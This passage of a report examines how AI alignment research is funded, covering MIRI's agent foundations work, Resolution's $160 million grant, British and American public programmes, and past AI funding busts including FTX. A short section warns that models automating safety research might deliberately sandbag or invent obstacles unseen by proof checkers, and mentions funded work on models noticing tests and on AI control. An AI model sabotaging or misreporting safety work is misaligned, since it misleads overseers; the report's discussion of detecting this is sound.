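The agent can therefore establish step 2 for a particular action only if *T* already proves that it is safe. The agent would have to check all of the successor's actions in advance, which would leave little point in building a successor that could find proofs the agent cannot. The agent could trust a successor that used a weaker set of rules, but that successor would need an even weaker set for its own replacement, and so on.

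Logical induction may offer a way around this. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The probabilities improve over time, so that no practical betting strategy can win unlimited money against them while risking only a limited amount. An agent that reasons with probabilities can place some trust in its successor without a complete proof.

A funder can pay a logician to check the proofs in agent foundations. It is much harder to find out whether a future AI will resemble the agents those proofs describe, and no experiment on today's models would settle that. Progress may also consist of learning that a natural definition doesn't work. Early steps towards an important theory could look as modest to a competent reviewer as five papers from a programme that will never produce one.

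In 2017 MIRI began keeping many of its results private (MIRI, *2017 in review*, 2018), which made its work even harder to judge. Demski came to believe that the secrecy slowed the research considerably, because the researchers got less feedback.

### Why MIRI gave up on the research

MIRI's leaders lost confidence in its technical research in two stages. In 2017 they had started a second line of research that involved more programming, hoping to find a practical way to build AI that people could align, without the standard methods for training neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that this project had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame the researchers, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory, but thought progress was too slow given how soon powerful AI might arrive.

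That judgement did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI continued to fund. The team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it, even though the organization had just received about $20 million in cryptocurrency.

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and policymakers had been more willing to listen to warnings about extinction. The institute now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team would leave and continue independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within the institute, but rapid progress in AI had made them increasingly pessimistic about its chances of getting significant results in time.

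MIRI was not short of money. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and had not held a fundraiser since 2019. It had considered keeping the agent foundations team as an independent group with restricted funding, but decided against it. In a discussion under MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, someone who appears to work there said its leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but still thought it was good that the research existed.

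MIRI also probably did not change course to please donors, because in 2024 it did not know whether the people who had paid for its research would pay for policy work. Many eventually did. Its December 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, and early in 2026 it received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor.

The researchers who left the institute, which had millions in reserve, had a harder time, and lack of money became a real obstacle for them. More than a month after losing the job, Demski had no new funding and was asking readers for monthly donations. Several former team members applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund through a new network called AFFINE, which received only fairly small sums.

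### What Timaeus could measure

Timaeus, the research group that later helped form Resolution, began with $143,000 in August 2023. The money came from Manifund's regranting programme, which gives individuals a budget for projects they choose. In an appeal for new donors, Manifund (2026) names the four people behind the grant. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had been a researcher at MIRI.

The group applies singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to neural networks. Training a network means adjusting a huge number of values until it makes few errors. A simple statistical model has one best setting of its values, like the lowest point in a bowl. In a neural network, many settings produce the same behaviour, so the low-error settings are more like valleys that widen, narrow and cross. Singular learning theory describes how the shape of those valleys affects what a network learns.

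In simplified form, a learner prefers the solution with the lowest score:

score = n × L + λ × log n

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *L* is the solution's average error. The learning coefficient, λ, is low when a large share of nearby settings work almost equally well. Suppose a crude solution has an error of 0.11 and a λ of 20, while an accurate one has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 100.

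| Training examples | Score of crude solution | Score of accurate solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 248 | 791 | Crude |
| 100,000 | 11,230 | 11,151 | Accurate |

With more data, the learner switches from the crude solution to the accurate one, sometimes suddenly. The formula describes an idealised learner that ordinary training only approximates, but researchers can estimate λ while a real network trains and look for moments when new structure forms inside it. If they could predict those moments, they might know when to intervene to stop a model from learning something dangerous.

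Researchers can compare the estimates of singular learning theory with what happens inside a network, so a funder who does not follow the mathematics can still ask whether the theory's predictions came true. Researchers cannot test work on tiling agents this way, because no existing AI chooses its successor by proving theorems about it.

The theory may show researchers when and where to influence a model's training, but not what behaviour to aim for, a large gap that Resolution acknowledges in its launch announcement. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute were working on that problem through scalable oversight, including debate between models. But a proof that honesty is the best strategy in a debate would be of little use if training never led a model to that strategy, and learning theory might show whether it will.

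The two groups merged to form Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the AI Security Institute and earlier helped develop RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind, leads it. Daniel Murfet, the head of research at Timaeus, gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on the theory. They want to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

### The $160 million grant and the case for automation

Resolution received its grant in July 2026 from Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far. Coefficient Giving committed $108 million and will add up to $52 million depending on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The $108 million alone would have funded MIRI for more than 14 years at its 2020 rate of spending.

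Resolution wants reasons beyond good test results to expect a model to behave well in situations that nobody can test safely, such as long projects in the outside world. One possible reason is a mathematical guarantee that a training method will make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare, given enough training time and data. Such guarantees exist for some simpler learning systems. Resolution does not expect to prove one for neural networks, but it hopes to prove some under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training closer to those assumptions.

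Its founders argue that AI can now do much of this work. They point to AI coding agents, which improved rapidly from late 2025 and can now run many experiments with little help. They also note that models have begun to produce new mathematics, including a disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The founders think theory suits automation especially well because it offers more ways to catch mistakes. A model can propose a theorem, try to prove it and then test its predictions on a trained network, dropping any idea that fails either check.

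Since then, AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, so the mathematical part of the argument looks stronger. But alignment researchers usually have to decide what "safe" or "honest" should mean before they have a precise statement to prove, and even a perfect proof is useless if the definition is bad. Resolution says that models still have worse judgement about such choices than the best researchers do, and that automation may not work in time even if the models are trying to help.

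The argument could apply to agent foundations too. Resolution lists agent foundations among the areas of theory that interest it, and expects that some of its ideas could improve the training of present-day models. By the time MIRI's team left, one commenter had argued that this kind of research should be ready for when AI could assist with it. MIRI's reserves would probably have kept the team together until mid-2026.

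MIRI's leaders and Coefficient Giving both believed that powerful AI might be only a few years away. In 2024, this belief made slow theoretical work look hopeless to MIRI. By 2026, the same rapid progress in AI had given Coefficient Giving a reason to think that theory could speed up.

### Smaller grants for other theory

Coefficient Giving has also backed theory with little connection to current models. It approved the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute before the institute had any results in the field, trusting an exceptional mathematician to find useful problems.

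The Corrigibility Research Fund, whose subject overlaps with agent foundations, is far smaller. Its manager, Max Harms, announced it in 2026, promising at least $200,000 in grants and prizes for the year and complaining that nearly all AI safety funding went to evaluations, control or interpretability.

The first round drew at least 100 applicants, who asked for a total of about $2.5 million, and eight got grants, according to the Corrigibility Research Fund. The $160 million for Resolution was about 64 times the total requested. By the end of September, the fund had also paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work, according to Manifund.

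In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Harms (2026) rated about 75% of the applications as not promising, 15% as promising and 10% as very promising, and then asked Anthropic's Claude for separate assessments. By Harms's ratings, around 25 applications were at least promising, three times as many as the fund could support. Harms wants more corrigibility research, so these ratings may be generous. With another million dollars, the fund could probably still have spent some of it reasonably, though not $160 million.

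### What best explains the difference?

Lack of money does not explain why MIRI's team stayed small after 2017. Open Philanthropy's refusal of a larger grant probably limited hiring in 2016, but MIRI raised much more over the next five years and chose to expand other work. Lack of money became a serious limit after the team left in 2024, as it was for the applicants the Corrigibility Research Fund turned down.

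Disappointing results explain more of the gap. Outside reviewers thought progress was limited, and MIRI's own leaders came to doubt that the work would succeed in time. Of all the work's patrons, those leaders understood it best and had the most reason to defend it, so their loss of hope is stronger evidence than Open Philanthropy's scepticism. But results alone cannot explain the $160 million, because Resolution says that no nonprofit working on alignment theory, including its own predecessors, has yet changed how developers train frontier models. Coefficient Giving funded Resolution for the results it expected, which were greater than those it expected from agent foundations.

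Distance from current models helps explain those expectations. Open Philanthropy's advisers objected in 2016 that MIRI's work would matter little if deep learning succeeded quickly, and deep learning has since advanced quickly. Timaeus studied the networks that companies build. But Harms's main proposal, to train an AI with corrigibility as its only goal, could also be tried on current models, and in an October 2025 interview with Wilbin, Harms could point to essentially no experiments on it. Being testable is therefore not enough to make a theory well funded. Tsimerman's grant also shows that a donor will sometimes pay for mathematics without such tests.

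The loss of researchers came too late to be the original cause, because MIRI's team was already small when it broke up. The loss may matter now, because a donor who wants to give tens of millions of dollars needs an organisation that can hire and manage people, and the agent foundations researchers no longer share one. Resolution, by contrast, had two established teams and a leader with experience at several large AI companies when it applied.

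Funders' preferences also played a part. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd (2024) reports that large safety funders had been moving away from agent foundations and interpretability towards more applied research. Kidd gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a programme that brings scholars from other fields into AI safety, and was also one of the four people behind Timaeus's first grant. But Kidd admitted to not knowing how to evaluate speculative basic research and preferred to rely on experts.

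PIBBSS itself was moving closer to experiments at the time. Kidd worried that this would make the programme easier to fund but less original. Its former leader, Nora Ammann, replied that the change came from dissatisfaction with the first two years. She had seen many appealing theories go nowhere because nothing in the real world could correct them. Donors' preferences and the researchers' own experience both favoured the change, so it is hard to tell which caused it.

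The record best supports a mixture of two explanations, limited results and distance from current models. Both made agent foundations hard for funders to judge, and rapid AI progress made funders less willing to wait for results. When funders could not judge the work themselves, their taste affected whom they trusted. Irving and Tsimerman had reputations that a donor could recognise without understanding every proof, while MIRI had impressed few prominent researchers outside its own circle. No agent foundations group with similar leaders and a similar plan for automation is publicly known to have asked Coefficient Giving for a comparable grant in 2026, so we cannot know whether Coefficient Giving would have refused.

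### Theory that depends on company models

Automation also makes theorists depend on AI companies. Agent foundations could survive on small grants because it needed little beyond salaries. Resolution needs large amounts of computing power and access to the best models, and it expects companies to keep some of those models private for long periods. It may have to invest heavily in security to use them. Even a company that wanted to help might be unable to share a model if others had a say in who could use it.

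Resolution stayed outside the AI companies partly so that it could speak freely if it found that alignment was harder than they claimed. It also wanted to avoid the pressure to work on the same few urgent problems as their safety teams. But it plans to use tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, so its progress will depend on products from the companies it may need to criticise. Even a company that doesn't fund Resolution could slow its research by raising prices or restricting access.

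The models may also make mistakes that people miss. Resolution warns that some will be very hard to catch, because the work depends on judgement about which theorems and experiments are worth pursuing.

A model might also deliberately do poor safety research without saying so. Proofs would only partly guard against this. Proof-checking software can reject an invalid proof, but it cannot detect whether a model gave up on a valid one. Resolution also hopes to discover obstacles that show why alignment is hard, and a model could mislead it by inventing some.

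Researchers can reduce the danger by giving the same problem to models from different companies, which Resolution already plans to do when checking work. They can also describe a task without mentioning safety and see whether the model does better. Both precautions require more computing, which a theorist on a small grant may not be able to afford.

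## Do governments and other patrons outside the boom fund different research?

Resolution's money comes from a technology fortune, but governments fund research mostly from taxes, so their choices are a useful comparison. If public programmes fund the same topics as AI companies and technology donors, boom-linked money is a weaker explanation for the mix of alignment research.

Governments fund some different research. Two British programmes pay for work in mathematics and economics that companies rarely publish on. The newest American programme focuses on interpretability, AI control and robustness, which companies and donors already support. The comparison with private funding is imperfect because AI companies help fund one of the British programmes, and Open Philanthropy helped fund an earlier American one.

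| Programme | Run by | Money | Subjects | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Over £27 million for about 60 projects | From complexity theory to experiments on language models | Closed |
| Safeguarded AI | Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | £59 million | Mathematical proofs of safety, with cybersecurity as the first use | Runs until the end of 2027 |
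| AI Forge | DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) | About $1.5 million per award | Interpretability, AI control, robustness to attack | Choosing projects |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF, with Open Philanthropy | $10.9 million for the first 11 projects | Robots and other systems that learn | Closed to new proposals |

The British sums are large for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight at around $12 million, a narrower count than Coefficient Giving's own figure for technical safety. The two British programmes total about $115 million over several years, less than Coefficient Giving's technical safety team granted in 2025 alone.

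### How the Alignment Project chose its topics

UK AISI said in its call for proposals that it had deliberately focused on areas that the AI safety community underrated. These areas range from cryptography and complexity theory to practical experiments, according to My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*. In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI groups its questions by academic discipline and suggests that readers go straight to their own. This sensibly avoids the high cost of changing topic that Myers measured, because a complexity theorist can contribute without first becoming a machine-learning engineer.

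Complexity theorists study how much computation a problem needs. They have shown that a checker with little computing power can sometimes verify the work of a much stronger machine that it does not trust. Suppose a machine claims that multiplying two huge tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third table, *C*. Repeating the multiplication would be slow. The checker can instead pick a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, and test whether:

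A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes far less work. If *C* is wrong, each test catches the error at least half the time, so a wrong answer has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 tests. This mathematics matters for scalable oversight because people who supervise an AI more capable than themselves face a similar problem. But the method needs a claim with an exact meaning, and "this advice is honest" does not yet have one.

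The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average grant was about £450,000. Three of the projects suggest how wide the range is:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible.
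- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how an AI's behaviour adapts to its users, and what designers could achieve by making it forget things. Nobody can order a human employee to forget, so existing economic theory has little to offer on this.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, both at Stanford, are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Developers currently find it hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach.

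Other grants fund research closer to what companies do. The ELLIS Institute (2026) received two years of funding for five researchers to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines a method in which developers try to improve a model's behaviour partway through its training. The Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving funded its researchers, and OpenAI and Anthropic published work on related methods the same year.

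The Alignment Project shows that a public funder can support an unusual mix of research. It is weaker evidence of what governments would fund without the boom, because AISI was funding research that others had neglected. If companies had not funded work on human feedback and interpretability, AISI might have considered those areas neglected too.

A few people also strongly influenced the choice. Members of the team that ran the fund, who think company safety research is too narrow, have since left to start Resolution. There they use Dustin Moskovitz's money to pursue the theory they had backed with public money. As with Warren Weaver at the Rockefeller Foundation, their beliefs seem to have mattered more than the source of the money.

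Their departure may have affected the fund. In February 2026, UK AISI promised a second round for the summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme that year as unlikely, although AISI still expected to make other academic grants. Budget decisions could also explain the change.

### Why Safeguarded AI changed course

ARIA began with an agenda that AI companies had largely left alone. Under its original plan, an AI working somewhere dangerous, such as a power grid, would have to get its decisions past a "gatekeeper" that demanded mathematical evidence of safety. This requires three things:

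1. A world model, which describes mathematically how the grid behaves and how uncertain that description is.
2. A specification of acceptable behaviour. For example, the AI's plan may raise the chance of a blackout by no more than a set amount compared with doing nothing.
3. A certificate, which is evidence that the plan meets the specification.

One kind of certificate is a barrier function, a formula *B* that gives a number for every state the grid could be in. In a simple version, *B* is zero or less wherever the grid might start, above zero in every dangerous state, and never rises while the AI is in control. The grid then cannot reach a dangerous state, because *B* would have to rise on the way. Finding a suitable *B* can be very hard, but an AI can search for one, and a small trusted program only has to check the three conditions. The guarantee still depends on the accuracy of the world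 model. If the model leaves out a faulty transformer, the grid could still black out even though the proof is valid.

ARIA has funded both theory and its applications. A University of Kent team works on the mathematics of programs that involve chance, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. An Oxford team aims to give numerical guarantees for AI that manages business processes, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Six other teams, from fields such as economics, law and philosophy, study questions such as who should decide which risks are acceptable.

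In November 2025 ARIA abandoned a competition for a team that would develop machine learning to use these tools. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency would probably have chosen no winner. Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and many of the abilities the team was meant to develop now looked likely to arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into mathematical tools.

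ARIA then cancelled a planned second phase of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would keep high-risk models off the open market, but they had not done so. The revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), adds that countries had become less likely to agree in time to require gatekeepers. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, had earlier led PIBBSS, so here too the same people have worked on both the public and charitable sides of the field.

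The speed of AI progress was enough to make ARIA change its priorities without an offer of money from the boom, and its overall budget stayed at £59 million. Investors had paid for much of that progress, so the boom still affected the research indirectly. ARIA also left AI companies the work it expected them to do anyway, which is a good reason for a public funder's topics to differ from theirs.

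The change of direction moves part of the programme away from alignment. ARIA now funds eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) advertised £2 million to £3.5 million per team, so eight teams would cost between £16 million and £28 million. A formally verified firewall can keep out an attacker, human or AI, but it does not make a model pursue what its users intend. Ammann's plan relies partly on other people's alignment research, because its benefits depend on how reliable and steerable frontier models remain.

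AI companies may benefit as well. Dalrymple expects them to train models on ARIA's free tools, because proof checkers give feedback that is hard to cheat. A proof has to cover every case, including those that a set of tests might miss. Such training could make models more capable as well as more reliable.

### Two American programmes

DARPA's *AI Forge report* (2026) makes the case for AI Forge by arguing that the market underfunds some problems. It says that AI for national security has to act faster than people can supervise, work with old equipment and pass strict certification, and that companies see no immediate profit in solving these problems.

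That is plausible for military uses, but the programme's research topics are hardly neglected. Companies publish a lot of interpretability research, and Coefficient Giving funds AI control generously. A military patron with its own reasons has therefore chosen much the same agendas as the boom's patrons. This is some of the best evidence that these agendas grew for reasons other than boom money, such as their usefulness to anyone who wants to rely on a language model.

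However, DARPA had outside input on its choice. The AI Forge forum brings together universities, government bodies and frontier AI companies, and the companies can argue for problems they already care about. There are also few results to examine. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects in August 2026, and the second round of applications closed only in November.

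The earlier NSF programme is more informative because it used a technology donor's money but funded a different mix of research. Open Philanthropy gave it $5 million to pass on to researchers. In its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF asked for ways to make systems robust to extreme events and to monitor them for unsafe behaviour. Winning topics included reinforcement learning guided by formal specifications, according to ExecutiveGov. One later project tests its methods on small self-driving cars and runs until July 2027, according to GrantEngine, a grants database.

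Open Philanthropy funded different subjects when it chose academic projects itself. In a separate set of grants worth $15.7 million, it supported interpretability, ways to measure and forecast risks, and better techniques for human feedback. The same fortune therefore paid for robotics and control engineering through NSF, and for work on language models and neural networks through Open Philanthropy's own grants. The most likely reason is that NSF wrote a broader call, attracted engineers and judged their proposals by its usual criteria. Open Philanthropy may also have wanted NSF to reach people it could not reach itself, in which case the difference was partly Open Philanthropy's choice.

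### Which agendas depend on public money?

The table below sorts examples from the four programmes by agenda and compares them with the 80 company papers from 2022 to mid-2024. The examples show the range of subjects but not how the programmes divided their money.

| Agenda | Publicly funded example | Programme | Company papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal guarantees | Guarantees for business-process AI | Safeguarded AI | Rare |
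| Economic theory | Incentives and memory in AI systems | Alignment Project | No separate count |
| Learning theory | More predictable training | Alignment Project | No separate count |
| Scalable oversight | LawZero's proposer and checker | Alignment Project | Common, within human feedback |
| Safety evaluations | Whether models notice tests | Alignment Project | Common |
| Interpretability | Planned awards | AI Forge | Common |
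| AI control | Planned awards | AI Forge | None |
| Robustness | Planned awards, small self-driving cars | AI Forge, NSF | Common |

The clearest difference is in research on formal guarantees. Companies had published very little of it, while governments on both sides of the Atlantic have funded it. Complexity theory is a second case, at least among the Alignment Project's priorities. Two of the fund's advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, specifically praise its pursuit of provable guarantees. AI control is a less clear case because companies took it up after the period the count covers.

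Coefficient Giving, a rich charitable funder, now supports work on formal guarantees and complexity theory too, through its grant to Resolution. Before that, public money helped keep this work going, because AISI employed Geoffrey Irving and his team while they developed their ideas.

### How public is the money?

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. Besides AI companies, the fund's backers include several charitable and venture funds and the governments of Canada and Australia. OpenAI and Microsoft joined only in February 2026, after AISI had published its priorities and chosen the first projects, so their money cannot explain those priorities. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the fund from the start, but it still supported a good deal of theory with no obvious use for either company.

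Larger company contributions are coming. According to Manifund, Nvidia promised in October 2026 to provide computing power for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which it valued at $250 million over five years. At that valuation, one year of the gift is worth more than the whole Alignment Project. ARIA is also a partner in the call for up to $10 million of multi-agent safety research that Google DeepMind joined.

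Governments also share some of the companies' aims. When the UK government announced the Alignment Project, it argued that solving alignment would remove a barrier to AI adoption and maintain Britain's competitive edge. DARPA's *AI Forge* rests on the hypothesis that this research will lead industry and federal agencies to adopt AI faster. An official who wants hospitals to trust AI has reason to fund much the same tests as a company that wants to sell AI to hospitals.

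Public excitement probably affects the timing of these programmes too. NSF published its call in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. Officials must have begun planning earlier, since a joint programme with an outside donor takes time to arrange. But a university could soon present the work as a response to the new technology. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, introduces a University of Pennsylvania project on safe learning by describing the spread of AI products since ChatGPT.

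### What universities can afford to study

Some of the difference between public and company research may come from who does the work, since most of the publicly funded projects described here are at universities, which have their own constraints. A complexity theorist can publish a good theorem in the usual journals even if no developer ever uses it, and proving it takes almost no computing power. A company researcher has less reason to spend a year on such a theorem.

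There is weak evidence from natural language processing that academic and industry researchers do different work. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) classified 100 random papers from a leading 2022 conference by their authors' employers. Interpretability and analysis featured in 11 of the 50 academic papers and five of the 44 with an industry author. New pretrained models, which cost far more to produce, featured in two academic papers and five industry ones. The researchers suggest that academics favour analysis partly because it needs little computing. With so few papers, these differences could easily be due to chance.

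Publishing habits also push researchers towards some topics. The 100 papers contained 73 claims of a record score on a standard test or a restricted version of one. A researcher studying a new safety problem that has no accepted test may struggle to impress reviewers, regardless of who funds the work.

Universities also depend on companies for materials. In the same sample, 43 of the 50 academic papers used at least one pretrained model, and industry had produced nearly all such models. Aitken and colleagues calculate that industry's share of the most important citations was at least three times what one would expect from the field's main archive, where 13.3% of papers had an industry author in 2022. But 44% of the papers in their own sample had an industry author, so the excess would be much smaller compared with other papers from leading conferences. They also note that reliance on industry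 does not prove that companies have captured the field.

A public patron can reduce this dependence by paying for computing. The Alignment Project offered cloud computing and credits for commercial models, worth up to £5 million, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board for AI Security Institute’s Alignment Project* (2025). This lets a university team run experiments it could not otherwise afford, though the team still depends on the companies' models, as Resolution does.

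## What happened to research when earlier boom money stopped?

Universities and governments have sometimes kept AI research going after other funders lost interest. The field has been through several booms and busts, including the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1980s mentioned in *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Few research directions ended completely. Most shrank, moved to another country or continued under a different name until somebody found a use for them.

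Alignment research has had one comparable funding shock, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, ending its founder's charitable fund. The field kept growing, but people who worked alone on small grants were much more vulnerable to the loss of money than established organisations.

### Machine translation after 1966

In the 1950s, American government agencies began paying for machine translation, largely to read Russian scientific papers. By the mid-1960s they had spent about $20 million and had appointed a committee, known as ALPAC, to assess the results. It reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and saw no immediate prospect of improvement.

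The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already explained one reason with the sentence "The box was in the pen". A human reader knows that "pen" here means an enclosure, because a box does not fit inside a writing pen. A program with only a dictionary and a grammar lacks the information to choose that meaning.

American agencies largely stopped funding machine translation for more than a decade. It survived where a funder had a definite need for it. The US Air Force used a commercial system called Systran to translate Russian, and the European Commission later bought it. Canada's government, which publishes in English and French, paid a group in Montreal whose program began translating weather forecasts in the 1970s. Forecasts use so few words and sentence patterns that Bar-Hillel's problem of ambiguous words rarely arises. In the late 1980s IBM researchers revived the wider field with a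 different approach, using statistics from the Canadian parliament's bilingual records.

### British AI and expert systems

Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI in 1972. In his report, published the following year, he saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but little in the general-purpose robots that were supposed to connect the two. He emphasised the "combinatorial explosion" in possibilities as problems grow. A program with ten options at each step has 100 possible two-step sequences but ten billion ten-step sequences, so a method that solves a toy problem may be useless on a real one.

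Edinburgh's robotics group, the best known in the country, lost much of its support. Other researchers there carried on with logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. This needed far less equipment than robotics. Large-scale government money returned in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, which Britain launched after Japan announced an ambitious computing project. Some researchers had left by then, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had studied neural networks in Edinburgh and moved to the United States after having trouble getting funding in Britain.

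Companies paid for much of the next boom, in expert systems. These programs apply rules collected from human specialists, such as "if the order includes this disk drive, add that cable". Digital Equipment Corporation used one to check computer orders and reported large savings. But each new product required more rules, and changing one rule could break others. Around 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems collapsed, because cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same job. DARPA cut its support for AI at about the same time.

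Most of the firms that made the specialised computers failed. Banks and insurers kept using similar rules in ordinary software, usually without calling it AI, but few customers paid for research on the larger aim of capturing human expertise in rules. Many researchers moved to methods based on probability or learning from data. Cyc, one of the most ambitious projects, tried to write down common-sense knowledge by hand and lasted for decades on money from companies and government contracts.

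### How neural networks survived

The perceptron, an early neural network, adds up weighted inputs and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book about what simple perceptrons cannot do. For example, no perceptron with a single layer can answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, it would need:

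- *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*, to answer "yes" when only one input is on
- 0 ≤ *t*, to answer "no" when both are off
- *a* + *b* ≤ *t*, to answer "no" when both are on

The first condition means that *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, which contradicts the last condition. A network with another layer can solve the problem, but at the time nobody had a good general method for training one.

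The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in 1996 that the book *Perceptrons* helped people justify a move away from neural networks that was already under way. He was disputing the usual story, in which the book proved that neural networks were a dead end and the funders left. Neural network researchers already knew about many of the limits it described, and some groups had moved to other work before it appeared. The American military's research agency was also putting much more money into symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit facts and rules. The effects of funding and scientific results are therefore hard to separate, even in this famous case.

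Some neural-network researchers continued their work outside mainstream AI. Bernard Widrow at Stanford applied related methods to filtering noise from signals, while Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan developed their own neural networks. A practical way to train networks with several layers revived interest in them in the mid-1980s, but by the early 2000s most machine-learning researchers again preferred other methods.

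The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) helped bring Hinton to Toronto in 1987, and in 2004 it began a programme under his leadership that included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The budget was modest, but the members already had university salaries, so a little money for meetings and joint work helped a great deal. In 2012 Hinton and two students, one of them Ilya Sutskever, won the image-recognition contest that helped start the present boom.

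CIFAR was only part of the reason. The winning network also needed fast graphics chips and a huge collection of labelled pictures, which the programme did not provide. But the programme kept experienced people in touch until those tools existed. The story is famous because it ended well, and nobody has counted the unpopular methods that never worked despite patient funding.

### What FTX paid for

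Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion, according to Fortune (2022). By late June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022) lists $20 million of this as AI spending, less than the fund gave to work on biological risks or to building up effective altruism.

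The fund gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each to give away. Staff checked their choices for possible harm and usually approved them within 72 hours. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants. The fund liked this method because it found projects that staff would have missed, although more than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant.

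The money funded very different kinds of work. Ought received $5 million for Elicit, which was funded as research on scalable oversight. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, received $1.5 million for alignment theory, to be shared with students and collaborators. A summer programme that taught machine learning and safety to up to 100 students had $490,000 available. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer projects, mostly in AI safety.

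*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that FTX's fund had given about $32 million to AI safety by August 2022. Open Philanthropy gave just over $70 million in all of 2022. Within six months, FTX had become one of the field's largest donors, and many newcomers had made plans that depended on its money.

### What recipients had to give back

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned and warned that it probably could not honour its promises, according to ABI (2023), a bankruptcy institute. Nobody has published a total for the alignment grants that the fund promised but never paid.

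Researchers who had already received their money could also lose it, because a bankrupt company's managers can try to recover recent payments for its creditors. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* leaves out grants after 1 August because recipients had to return many of them. Some organisations stopped spending money they already had in case they owed it to FTX's creditors.

Batycka reports in *FTX-backed charity returns $27m following Bankman-Fried’s fraud revelation* that Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several effective altruist projects, agreed to repay $26.8 million. That figure covers far more than alignment research. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works mainly on theory, said it intended to return its $1.25 million grant, according to Longterm Wiki. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of the same amount to the center, spread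 over two years. This grant looks like a replacement, although Open Philanthropy did not describe it as one.

FTX put much more money into Anthropic than into all its alignment grants combined. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times count of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI organisations, including a $500 million investment in Anthropic. Because FTX had bought shares, Anthropic kept the cash and the shares went to FTX's creditors.

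The managers of the bankruptcy sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion in total. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports that an investment company linked to Abu Dhabi's government bought nearly $500 million of the shares in the largest sale, which was worth $884 million. The trading firm Jane Street bought nearly $100 million.

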